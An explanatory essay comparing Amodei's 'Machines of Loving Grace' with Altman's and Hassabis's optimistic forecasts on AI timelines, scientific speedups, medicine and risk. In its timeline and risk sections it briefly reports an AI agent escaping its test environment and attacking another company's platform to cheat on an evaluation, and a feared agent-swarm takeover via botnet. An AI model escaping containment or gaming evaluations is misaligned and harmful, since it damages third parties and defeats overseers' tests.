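# "Machines of Loving Grace" compared with the optimistic essays and statements of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis

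## The essays and interviews, and the argument each leader makes

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how good the world could become if very capable AI arrives and goes well. Two other leaders of AI laboratories made optimistic cases at about the same time. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote three short blog posts between September 2024 and June 2025. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made his case mostly in interviews, where he described "radical abundance", a world in which AI has removed most scarcity by solving problems such as disease and energy. All three expect AI to speed up science and make people healthier and richer, but they give different reasons, and any one man's reasons could turn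 out wrong while the others' held up.

They also mean different things by advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, commonly means AI at human level across many fields. Altman used that rough meaning in *Three Observations* (2025), while calling the term "weakly defined". Hassabis sets a higher bar. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, he reserved the word for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including the ability to think of a good new hypothesis. He suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version of the test, with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's papers of 1905 as the target, alongside Hassabis's October 2026 interview with *The Wall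 Street Journal*. Superintelligence, the goal Altman names for OpenAI, means AI far more capable than any human.

Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and overhyped, so he writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person could do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he measures his forecasts from the day it exists.

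### The texts

Amodei opens the essay by explaining why he and Anthropic seldom write about AI's benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits regardless, whereas people's choices can change the risks a great deal, so effort spent on the risks achieves more. He worries that a company praising its own product sounds like a propagandist, and adds that doing too much of it is "bad for your soul". He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, makes serious claims sound unreal. He still wrote the essay because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people, who also need something to hope for.

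Altman shows less of this reluctance. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he argued that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had brought superintelligence within sight. He gave no reason for the timing of the post, as heise online noted in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wondered whether it was meant to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. OpenAI later used the phrase "the Intelligence Age" for its first television advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl (*Introducing the Intelligence Age*). Amodei said he was wary of this kind of use, though it has no bearing on whether Altman is right. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman claimed that the takeoff had already started.

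Hassabis sets out his view less fully, in interviews and posts, so a reader has to piece the argument together. The phrase "radical abundance" reached a wide audience through an interview with *Wired*, which *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quoted in *Fortune*. The conversation with Manyika is fuller and more technical, but Manyika is a colleague and does not press him hard. Hassabis has since become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, a move that *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, with an opening piece by Hassabis, Manyika and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder. That piece calls for interdisciplinary work on what AGI will mean for humanity,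 so the interviews remain the better source on why he expects abundance.

| Leader and company | Text | Date | Form and length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | 23 September 2024 | Short blog post | None given |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Essay, about 14,500 words | To sketch a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right" |
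| Altman, OpenAI | *Three Observations* | February 2025 | Blog post, about 1,200 words | To "understand the moment we are in" |
| Altman, OpenAI | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | June 2025 | Blog post, about 1,700 words | None given |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | *Wired* interview, quoted by Burleigh | June 2025 | Magazine interview | None of his own |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Hassabis and Manyika | Winter/Spring 2026 | Journal interview, a few thousand words | To discuss AI and science |

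### Amodei: what more thinking can speed up

Amodei rejects two views of how fast the country of geniuses would get things done. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within days. He objects that building hardware and running experiments take time. The second is that data and social friction already set the pace of progress, so smarter minds would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would speed up progress.

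To work out what lies between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much, and economists would say the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence by asking how much faster a task goes when more or better thinking goes into it and everything else stays fixed. These "returns to intelligence" are high for some tasks and close to zero for others, depending on what else is in short supply.

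"Machines of Loving Grace" lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide at their own pace, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, as in a chaotic system such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Small errors grow exponentially in such a system, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, trial requirements, habits and fears, which held back nuclear power and supersonic flight even though both worked. The fifth is physical laws, which set limits such as the speed of light and the minimum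 energy needed to erase a bit.

Amodei expects these constraints to limit AI at first, but less and less as it finds ways around all of them except the physical laws. A clever enough scientist who cannot speed up a mouse, for example, can look for a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen, but expects a smaller effect than many people imagine, because a smarter system still has to wait for the same slow experiments.

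Amodei works through the method using biology. He argues that powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. This is his answer to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for them because they think it can analyse data but not improve it.

Amodei claims that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them, such as gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells. He argues that these discoveries depend on skill, because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which would be odd if they came mainly from luck or from running more experiments. Scientists could often have made them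 years earlier. They had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries began as side projects with few resources, so large budgets do not explain them. Many also do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

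Amodei's figures of one discovery a year and half of all progress are his own estimates, and he hedges both. The evidence for skill can also be explained in other ways. The same people may keep succeeding because early success brings money, equipment and good students, and a gap of 25 years can mean that other tools had to mature first. If so, the delay was serial, and more intelligence does not remove serial delays.

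Amodei's tenfold speedup also depends on his claim that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, the whole field speeds up by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times. Five to ten years would then yield about 28 to 55 years of progress. His claim is plausible if AI does nearly all the work biologists do, but much less so if hospitals, factories and trials go on at their old speed.

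Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the effect was large. If AI produces drugs that clearly work, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts at the hard ones.

Amodei stops at tenfold because of the delay before results arrive. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which averages at least 100 years of progress per year. The longer period allows time for work that must be done in sequence. If a cure takes three year-long rounds of testing, it will take at least three years, however many laboratories work in parallel. Adding laboratories increases the number of cures that arrive in the third year but doesn't make the first arrive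 sooner. This is probably the most careful step in the essay, and it would hold even if his tenfold estimate were far too low or too high.

### Altman: what intelligence costs and what it is worth

Amodei asks what a given amount of intelligence could do, while Altman asks how much intelligence money can buy. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman named two ingredients, intelligence to generate ideas and energy to make them happen, in a passage that Morris (2024) quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. He set out the economics five months later in *Three Observations*.

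Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are mainly data and the computing power for training and running the model. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

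The first observation means that more money reliably buys a better model, but with steeply diminishing returns. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, every equal gain multiplies the bill by the same factor. If we measure gains in steps that each multiply the bill by ten, the bill after six steps is a million times what it was at the start.

Whether that spending is worthwhile depends on how much value each step adds. Value would have to rise tenfold per step to keep up with cost. Exponential growth can fall short of this: if value doubles with every step, it rises 64-fold after six steps, while cost rises a millionfold. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself keeps growing. If value doubles on the first step, then quadruples, then rises 8-fold, 16-fold, 32-fold and 64-fold, it has grown about two-million-fold after six steps and overtaken cost. With such growth, more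 spending eventually pays off, wherever one starts. The case for ever larger investment therefore depends on the third observation, for which the essay offers no evidence.

Altman's illustration is an AI agent that can do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He asks readers to imagine a million of them. But a million copies of a fairly junior engineer show the value of having more workers at one level of ability, and his claim is about what happens when the level rises. He could defend it better by pointing to reliability. If a job has 100 steps and any error spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time gets the whole job right 37% of the time, while one at 99.9% does so 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can thus turn a tool that needs constant checking into one that people can leave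 alone. This explains sharp jumps in value at certain thresholds, but it doesn't show that the jumps keep getting bigger, because a system cannot get a job right more than 100% of the time, and further growth would have to come from harder jobs.

AI's value to society may also differ from its returns to investors. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that few people now think about transistor companies. If AI's gains spread the same way, the public may benefit greatly while the people who paid for the data centers do not, and the investment could then stop after all.

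Altman's second observation is that the price of using AI falls about tenfold a year. His example is the price per token (a token is a short chunk of text), which he says fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. That period was some 14 to 18 months, depending on which months one counts, so the yearly fall was between 28-fold and 73-fold. The example supports the direction of his claim and suggests that tenfold is a cautious figure, but it covers one pair of models from one company, and Altman does not give the prices behind it. Even at tenfold a year, his contrast with Moore's law is fair, since doubling every 18 months gives a fourfold gain in three years, compared with a thousandfold under his rule.

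Altman's rule about falling prices covers the cost of using AI at a given level, and he makes no matching claim about the cost of training a better model. If training costs fell at the same rate, a step that costs ten times too much today would be affordable in a year, and the first observation would be much less discouraging.

*The Gentle Singularity* supplies part of what is missing by describing several loops in which AI helps produce more AI. In the first, researchers use AI to do AI research. Altman writes that scientists already report being two or three times more productive, and that doing a decade of research in a year, or a month, would completely change the rate of progress. He calls the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people are still directing the work. In the second loop, AI creates economic value, which pays for more infrastructure to run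 it. In the third, people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more robots, chip plants and data centers.

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity if robots can build more robots, as well as the chips and data centers that AI runs on. He says an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, so one kilowatt-hour covers nearly 3,000 queries. His forecast depends heavily on the robots because chips and data centers also cost money.

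In Amodei's terms, the loops are meant to remove bottlenecks one at a time. Robots that build factories would speed up much of the outside world, but they would not make cells grow faster or an ageing study finish sooner. The two men therefore disagree most about medicine, where the slow steps are biological, and less about software and manufacturing.

### Hassabis: solving the problems that unlock others

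Hassabis has described the plan behind DeepMind in two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. His idea of "root-node problems" makes the second step more reasonable, since taking on every problem in turn would be hopeless. He told Manyika to picture all knowledge as a tree, where some problems sit at the base of whole branches and solving one opens up everything above it. Protein structure was such a problem, and he puts fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics in the same class.

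He uses the term more loosely in the *Wired* interview, where, as Burleigh quotes it, the root-node problems are "curing terrible diseases, much healthier and longer lifespans, finding new energy sources". Most of these are benefits that could follow from solving root-node problems. A researcher who has solved the structure of a protein, for example, can still be a long way from curing anyone.

Hassabis's model case is AlphaFold, which he called "the big proof point" in a podcast interview with Hannah Fry that Versolexis transcribed as *The future of intelligence*. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Biologists had been trying for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. An average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold learned which shapes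 are plausible from some 150,000 real structures that structural biologists had worked out in the laboratory over thirty to forty years. It could then predict a new structure in seconds. Within about a year, DeepMind had run it on all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database.

Hassabis draws three tests from this for whether today's methods suit a problem. The problem should amount to a search through an enormous number of combinations. It should come with enough data to learn what good solutions look like, or a simulator that can generate more. It should also have a clear objective, such as winning a game or finding the state of lowest energy. Go, the board game that DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered in 2016, passes all three tests, with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions and an unambiguous winner.

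The tests help identify where the next successes will be harder. Hassabis's long-standing ambition is a virtual cell, a simulation good enough for scientists to run most experiments on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. If it worked, it would directly address the first of Amodei's bottlenecks. But AlphaFold 3, the current step towards it, models interactions between pairs of molecules, while a living cell has cascades involving many at once. Hassabis also doesn't point to any data on whole cells comparable to those 150,000 structures. Ageing has trouble with the third test as well. Amodei writes that the most important missing piece may be a reliable biological marker of how fast a person is ageing, and without one a search has no clear score to improve.

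Hassabis and Amodei both cite AlphaFold as evidence. Amodei dedicates his essay to the 2024 Nobel laureates in chemistry, including Hassabis, but he regards AlphaFold as a narrow tool and a proof of principle, and his forecast depends on an AI that can do a biologist's whole job. Hassabis expected less in his conversation with Manyika. He said that for the next decade or so, people would supply the hypotheses and AI would make their work perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. His nearer-term forecast could therefore come true through a series of tools like AlphaFold, even if no AI ever did a biologist's whole job.

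The last step, from solved science to radical abundance, is the least developed part of the argument. Hassabis says that abundance should follow "if everything goes well", but he doesn't explain how in either interview. One possible argument is that nearly everything people buy takes energy and materials to make, so a cheap new source of energy and better materials would lower the price of most other things. Altman makes a similar point when he writes that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress. But a scientific solution doesn't by itself make energy cheap. Somebody still has to finance the power plants, get permission for them and build them, and Amodei himself gives nuclear power as an example of a technology that worked and then ran into regulation and fear.

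## When advanced AI arrives and how much it improves life

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all predicted when advanced AI will arrive, but their predictions refer to different milestones. Amodei predicts when powerful AI will arrive, then allows several years for biologists to make use of it. Altman's prediction is for superintelligence, and Hassabis's is for AGI under his own strict definition.

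### The dates

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. His estimate of 5 to 10 years for the benefits is counted from its arrival. If it came in 2026, the benefits would follow between 2031 and 2036, and any delay would push them back by the same amount. Since 2026 was only the earliest date he considered, the essay would not be refuted if powerful AI had not arrived by the end of that year.

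Amodei made a firmer prediction in 2025, when he told an audience in Paris to expect a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. At Davos in January 2026, in a discussion that the World Economic Forum transcribed, he said he didn't think this prediction would turn out to be "that far off". He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors. He said models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, although making chips and training models would still take time. He found it hard to imagine the whole process taking more than a few years.

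In a post published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", and that it might take longer. From that date, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. Morris stretched the phrase to 5,000 days, which would end in mid-2038. The forecast is so loose that most outcomes would fit it. Altman made predictions that are easier to check in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

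In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked another company's platform to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that a singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas this agent was pursuing a task people had given it. Altman uses the word more loosely. In his essay the singularity "happens bit by bit", and it is hard to say what evidence would show that such a process hadn't begun.

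Hassabis has revised his date most often, though transcripts show a smaller shift than press accounts do. According to 程, his estimate was 5 to 10 years for a long time, then 3 to 5 at the start of 2026 and 2 to 3 in October. In the transcripts, he gave a 50% chance in 2025 of AGI by the end of the decade, and at Davos he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". In April 2026 the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked him whether his forecast of a "very good chance" within five years was closer than he used to think. "Not really," he replied, according to Versolexis's transcript, recalling that he and Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years.

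Hassabis shortened his forecast slightly in May, when he told Axios that AGI could come in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*). He still broadly expected it around 2030, but now saw 2029 as possible. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives his June estimate as three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. The October figure comes from *The Wall Street Journal*. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, takes it to mean 2028 or 2029, but notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

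| When he said it | Hassabis's forecast for AGI | Date it implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | About 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | Same timeline | About 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | Four years or sooner | About 2030, possibly 2029 | Axios |
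| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

Much of the apparent change is due to time passing. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 will say "five years" in 2025 and "a bit over three" in late 2026 without changing his mind. Hassabis has brought his date forward by perhaps one or two years, and he sounds more confident. He also told Axios that he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare more urgently, so his wording reflects that aim as well as his expectations.

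### The promised benefits

Amodei expects medicine to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most genetic disease, and prevent Alzheimer's, though he thinks existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. He also expects people to control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and to live to about 150. He thinks most mental illness would be curable, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD, but conditions built into the structure of the brain, perhaps including psychopathy, would be harder to cure. He leaves out mind uploading, which he thinks is possible in principle but unlikely within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving.

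Amodei's list is meant to match what human scientists would achieve unaided in 50 to 100 years, so some items can be checked against the trends he cites. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, which fits his prediction about "most cancer". But he also says that cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases seem possible, and at 2% a year a 95% cut in deaths would take almost 150 years. He must therefore be counting on faster progress than the trend, such as from the drugs he mentions that would catch cancer before it grows.

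The case for doubling the human lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". As he concedes, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but that is well short of doubling it. Ten years is also too short to see whether a treatment lets people live to 150, so scientists would have to judge it by reliable markers of ageing, which they do not yet have.

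For mental illness, Amodei offers no comparable trend in patients' outcomes. He points to the rapid progress of neuroscience since the 1950s and to several routes forward, from new drugs to an AI coach that helps people keep to a treatment. A more unusual route is to experiment on artificial neural networks, which is far easier than experimenting on a living brain. He notes that a mechanism researchers found in AI systems was later found in mice. He also says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease, and this part of the forecast deserves less weight than the part on cancer.

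Altman makes bigger promises with less detail. In the passage that Morris quotes from *The Intelligence Age*, he predicts that people will one day find it ordinary to repair the climate, found a colony in space and complete physics, but he gives no dates. *The Gentle Singularity* does give a date, suggesting that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, though Altman qualifies this with "maybe". It would also be hard to know that physics was complete, because an unexpected measurement could always reopen it.

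Hassabis's list overlaps with both. In a February 2026 podcast, which Lichtenberg covered in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (2026), he forecast personalised treatments, cures for major diseases, and new materials that help solve the energy problem through fusion or better solar power. He told Hannah Fry, in the interview transcribed by Versolexis, that cheap clean energy would allow desalination plants almost everywhere, and rocket fuel made by splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen.

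He is less consistent about when this will happen. In his 2025 interview with *Wired*, he expected travel to the stars to begin around 2030. The nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light-years away, so this could only have meant early preparations. In February 2026 he put the "new golden era of discovery" 10 to 15 years ahead, with star travel as an eventual result. Two months later, he hoped the golden age would begin in "5-plus years".

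### How fast the benefits could come

Amodei expects experiments and institutions to slow the progress powerful AI can make, while Altman is open to AI doing a decade of research in a year, or even in a month. A decade in a year is a tenfold speedup, the same as Amodei's forecast for biology, but a decade in a month is a 120-fold speedup, well above that forecast.

Altman and Amodei may disagree less than the gap between their numbers suggests, since Altman was writing about AI research, where many experiments run on computers, and Amodei was writing about research on cells and patients. But Amodei's remarks at Davos about chips and training time imply that an AI laboratory with far better ideas would still have to wait for hardware to test them.

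Altman also says that rapid change will feel "impressive but manageable". He describes progress as looking vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back. This is a claim about how people adapt, and it could be true at either speed. People got used to ChatGPT quickly, but losing a profession or watching a parent recover from Alzheimer's would be a larger adjustment, and Altman himself expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear.

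Hassabis often describes AGI as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, as he did at Stanford in June in a conversation published by McDowell (2026). Taken literally, that means change at 100 times the rate of the Industrial Revolution. Yet his timetable for medicine is slower than Amodei's. He told Stebbings, in the Versolexis transcript, that a complete system for designing drugs should be ready in 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. Clinical trials would still take many years after that. Once a few dozen AI-designed drugs had completed the whole process, regulators could check the models' predictions against the results, and perhaps ten years later they might trust the models enough to skip animal tests or raise doses faster.

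Hassabis expects the drug-design tools to be finished in the years when Amodei hopes to see most diseases beaten. Their timelines differ partly because they have different views of what persuades regulators. Amodei relies on the size of a drug's effect, which can show up in one short trial, whereas Hassabis thinks regulators will first want a record of many successful predictions. Hassabis has more direct experience here, as the head of the drug company Isomorphic Labs. But he is describing a drug-design system rather than millions of AI scientists, and Amodei would expect those scientists to find quicker ways to test drugs as well.

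### The record to December 2026

AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written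 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 has therefore come true, at least in mathematics. Proving unsolved theorems is also one of the abilities in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, but the definition includes much more, such as working unsupervised for days or weeks. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a person would need for the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Todd reports that models passed three hours in April 2026, and he thought they were on track for about six by the end of the year. They are still some way short of completing week-long tasks at that level of reliability.

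Progress in mathematics may not mean similar progress in biology, for a reason Hassabis gave in a World Economic Forum discussion at Davos. He said that a computer can verify a proof or run code, but a chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction about it was right. He also thought that coming up with a new question or theory was much harder than settling an existing conjecture. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were both existing questions, so solving them is not enough to meet his test for AGI.

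AI has achieved much less in medicine so far. The closest to a direct test of Hassabis's argument is Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun off in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's methods into drugs. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. According to The Paper (澎湃新闻), its design software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting the hardest cases of small molecules binding to proteins. Yet in October its drugs for cancer and immune disease were still in preclinical studies, and the company planned to start its first human trial by the end of the year. Five years from founding to a first patient isn't fast for a drug company, although Isomorphic spent part of that time building its tools.

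Insilico Medicine, another company that uses AI to design drugs, got further sooner. In *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial of its drug rentosertib in 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was mainly designed to test safety, so the drug needs a larger trial.

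Neither company's experience shows that AI has made trials faster. Lichtenberg reports that Hassabis hopes to make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient" by moving it from the laboratory to the computer, but that gain applies only to discovery. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, making discovery a thousand times faster would still leave a process of about eight years. Hassabis granted in his October interview, summarised in InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), that AI-designed drugs take time to develop and test. None of this counts against Amodei yet, because his forecast covers only the period after powerful AI exists.

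Altman's forecast about robots is for 2027, so it is too early to judge. Its wording also makes it easy to meet, since industrial robots have done real-world tasks for decades. His larger argument depends on general-purpose machines that can mine, drive and build without help. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid called NEO, and planned to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Such a robot still needs a person for unfamiliar work, so it could not take over a supply chain.

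Todd, a writer on AI who published an argument for AGI by 2030 in early 2025, scored about 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that anything promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

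Forecasters did better over shorter periods. In a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People seem to have predicted the next year's progress well but underestimated how much it would speed up the year after.

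Todd's rule can roughly correct the leaders' dates. It widens Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years to a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule is about six-month promises, so applying it to a forecast of several years is a large extrapolation. The scores also measure AI's abilities and revenue, not health, and Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. The leaders have earned some trust about how quickly AI improves, but their forecasts of cures remain almost untested.

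### What would settle the dispute over speed

The number to watch is how long one very effective drug takes to get from first design to approval once AI can do a biologist's whole job. The number of new drugs would not settle the disagreement, because both Amodei and Altman expect many more of them. If Amodei is right, the time from design to approval will fall to about a year and then stay near there as AI keeps improving, while the number of drugs in testing climbs. If it keeps falling, to months and then weeks, the limits he describes will have slowed progress much less than he expected, and Altman's faster scenario will become believable for medicine too. If it stays close to a decade even for drugs with large, obvious effects, both men will have overestimated how quickly institutions change, and Hassabis's longer timetable will look like the better guide.

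## The risks, and how the gains should be shared

Forecasts of cures and growth assume that AI does what people want and that its benefits reach people who don't own any of it. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei leaves the first assumption unexamined because he wanted to describe the future that the risks might prevent. He sets out his view of the risks in later essays, which grew more urgent during 2026.

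### Amodei's case for slowing down

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five risks. AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them. Small groups might use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments might use it to build a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. The last two risks are economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) judged the remedies more worth reading than the warnings, and Amodei has kept adding remedies.

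In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days later, the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Parekh adds that the government acted on a report of a weakness that outside experts found in every leading model.

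By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

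He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei still rejects a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. In his view, developers can change the odds of disaster by how they train, test and guard their models.

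In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

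Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, and so does much of the progress. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

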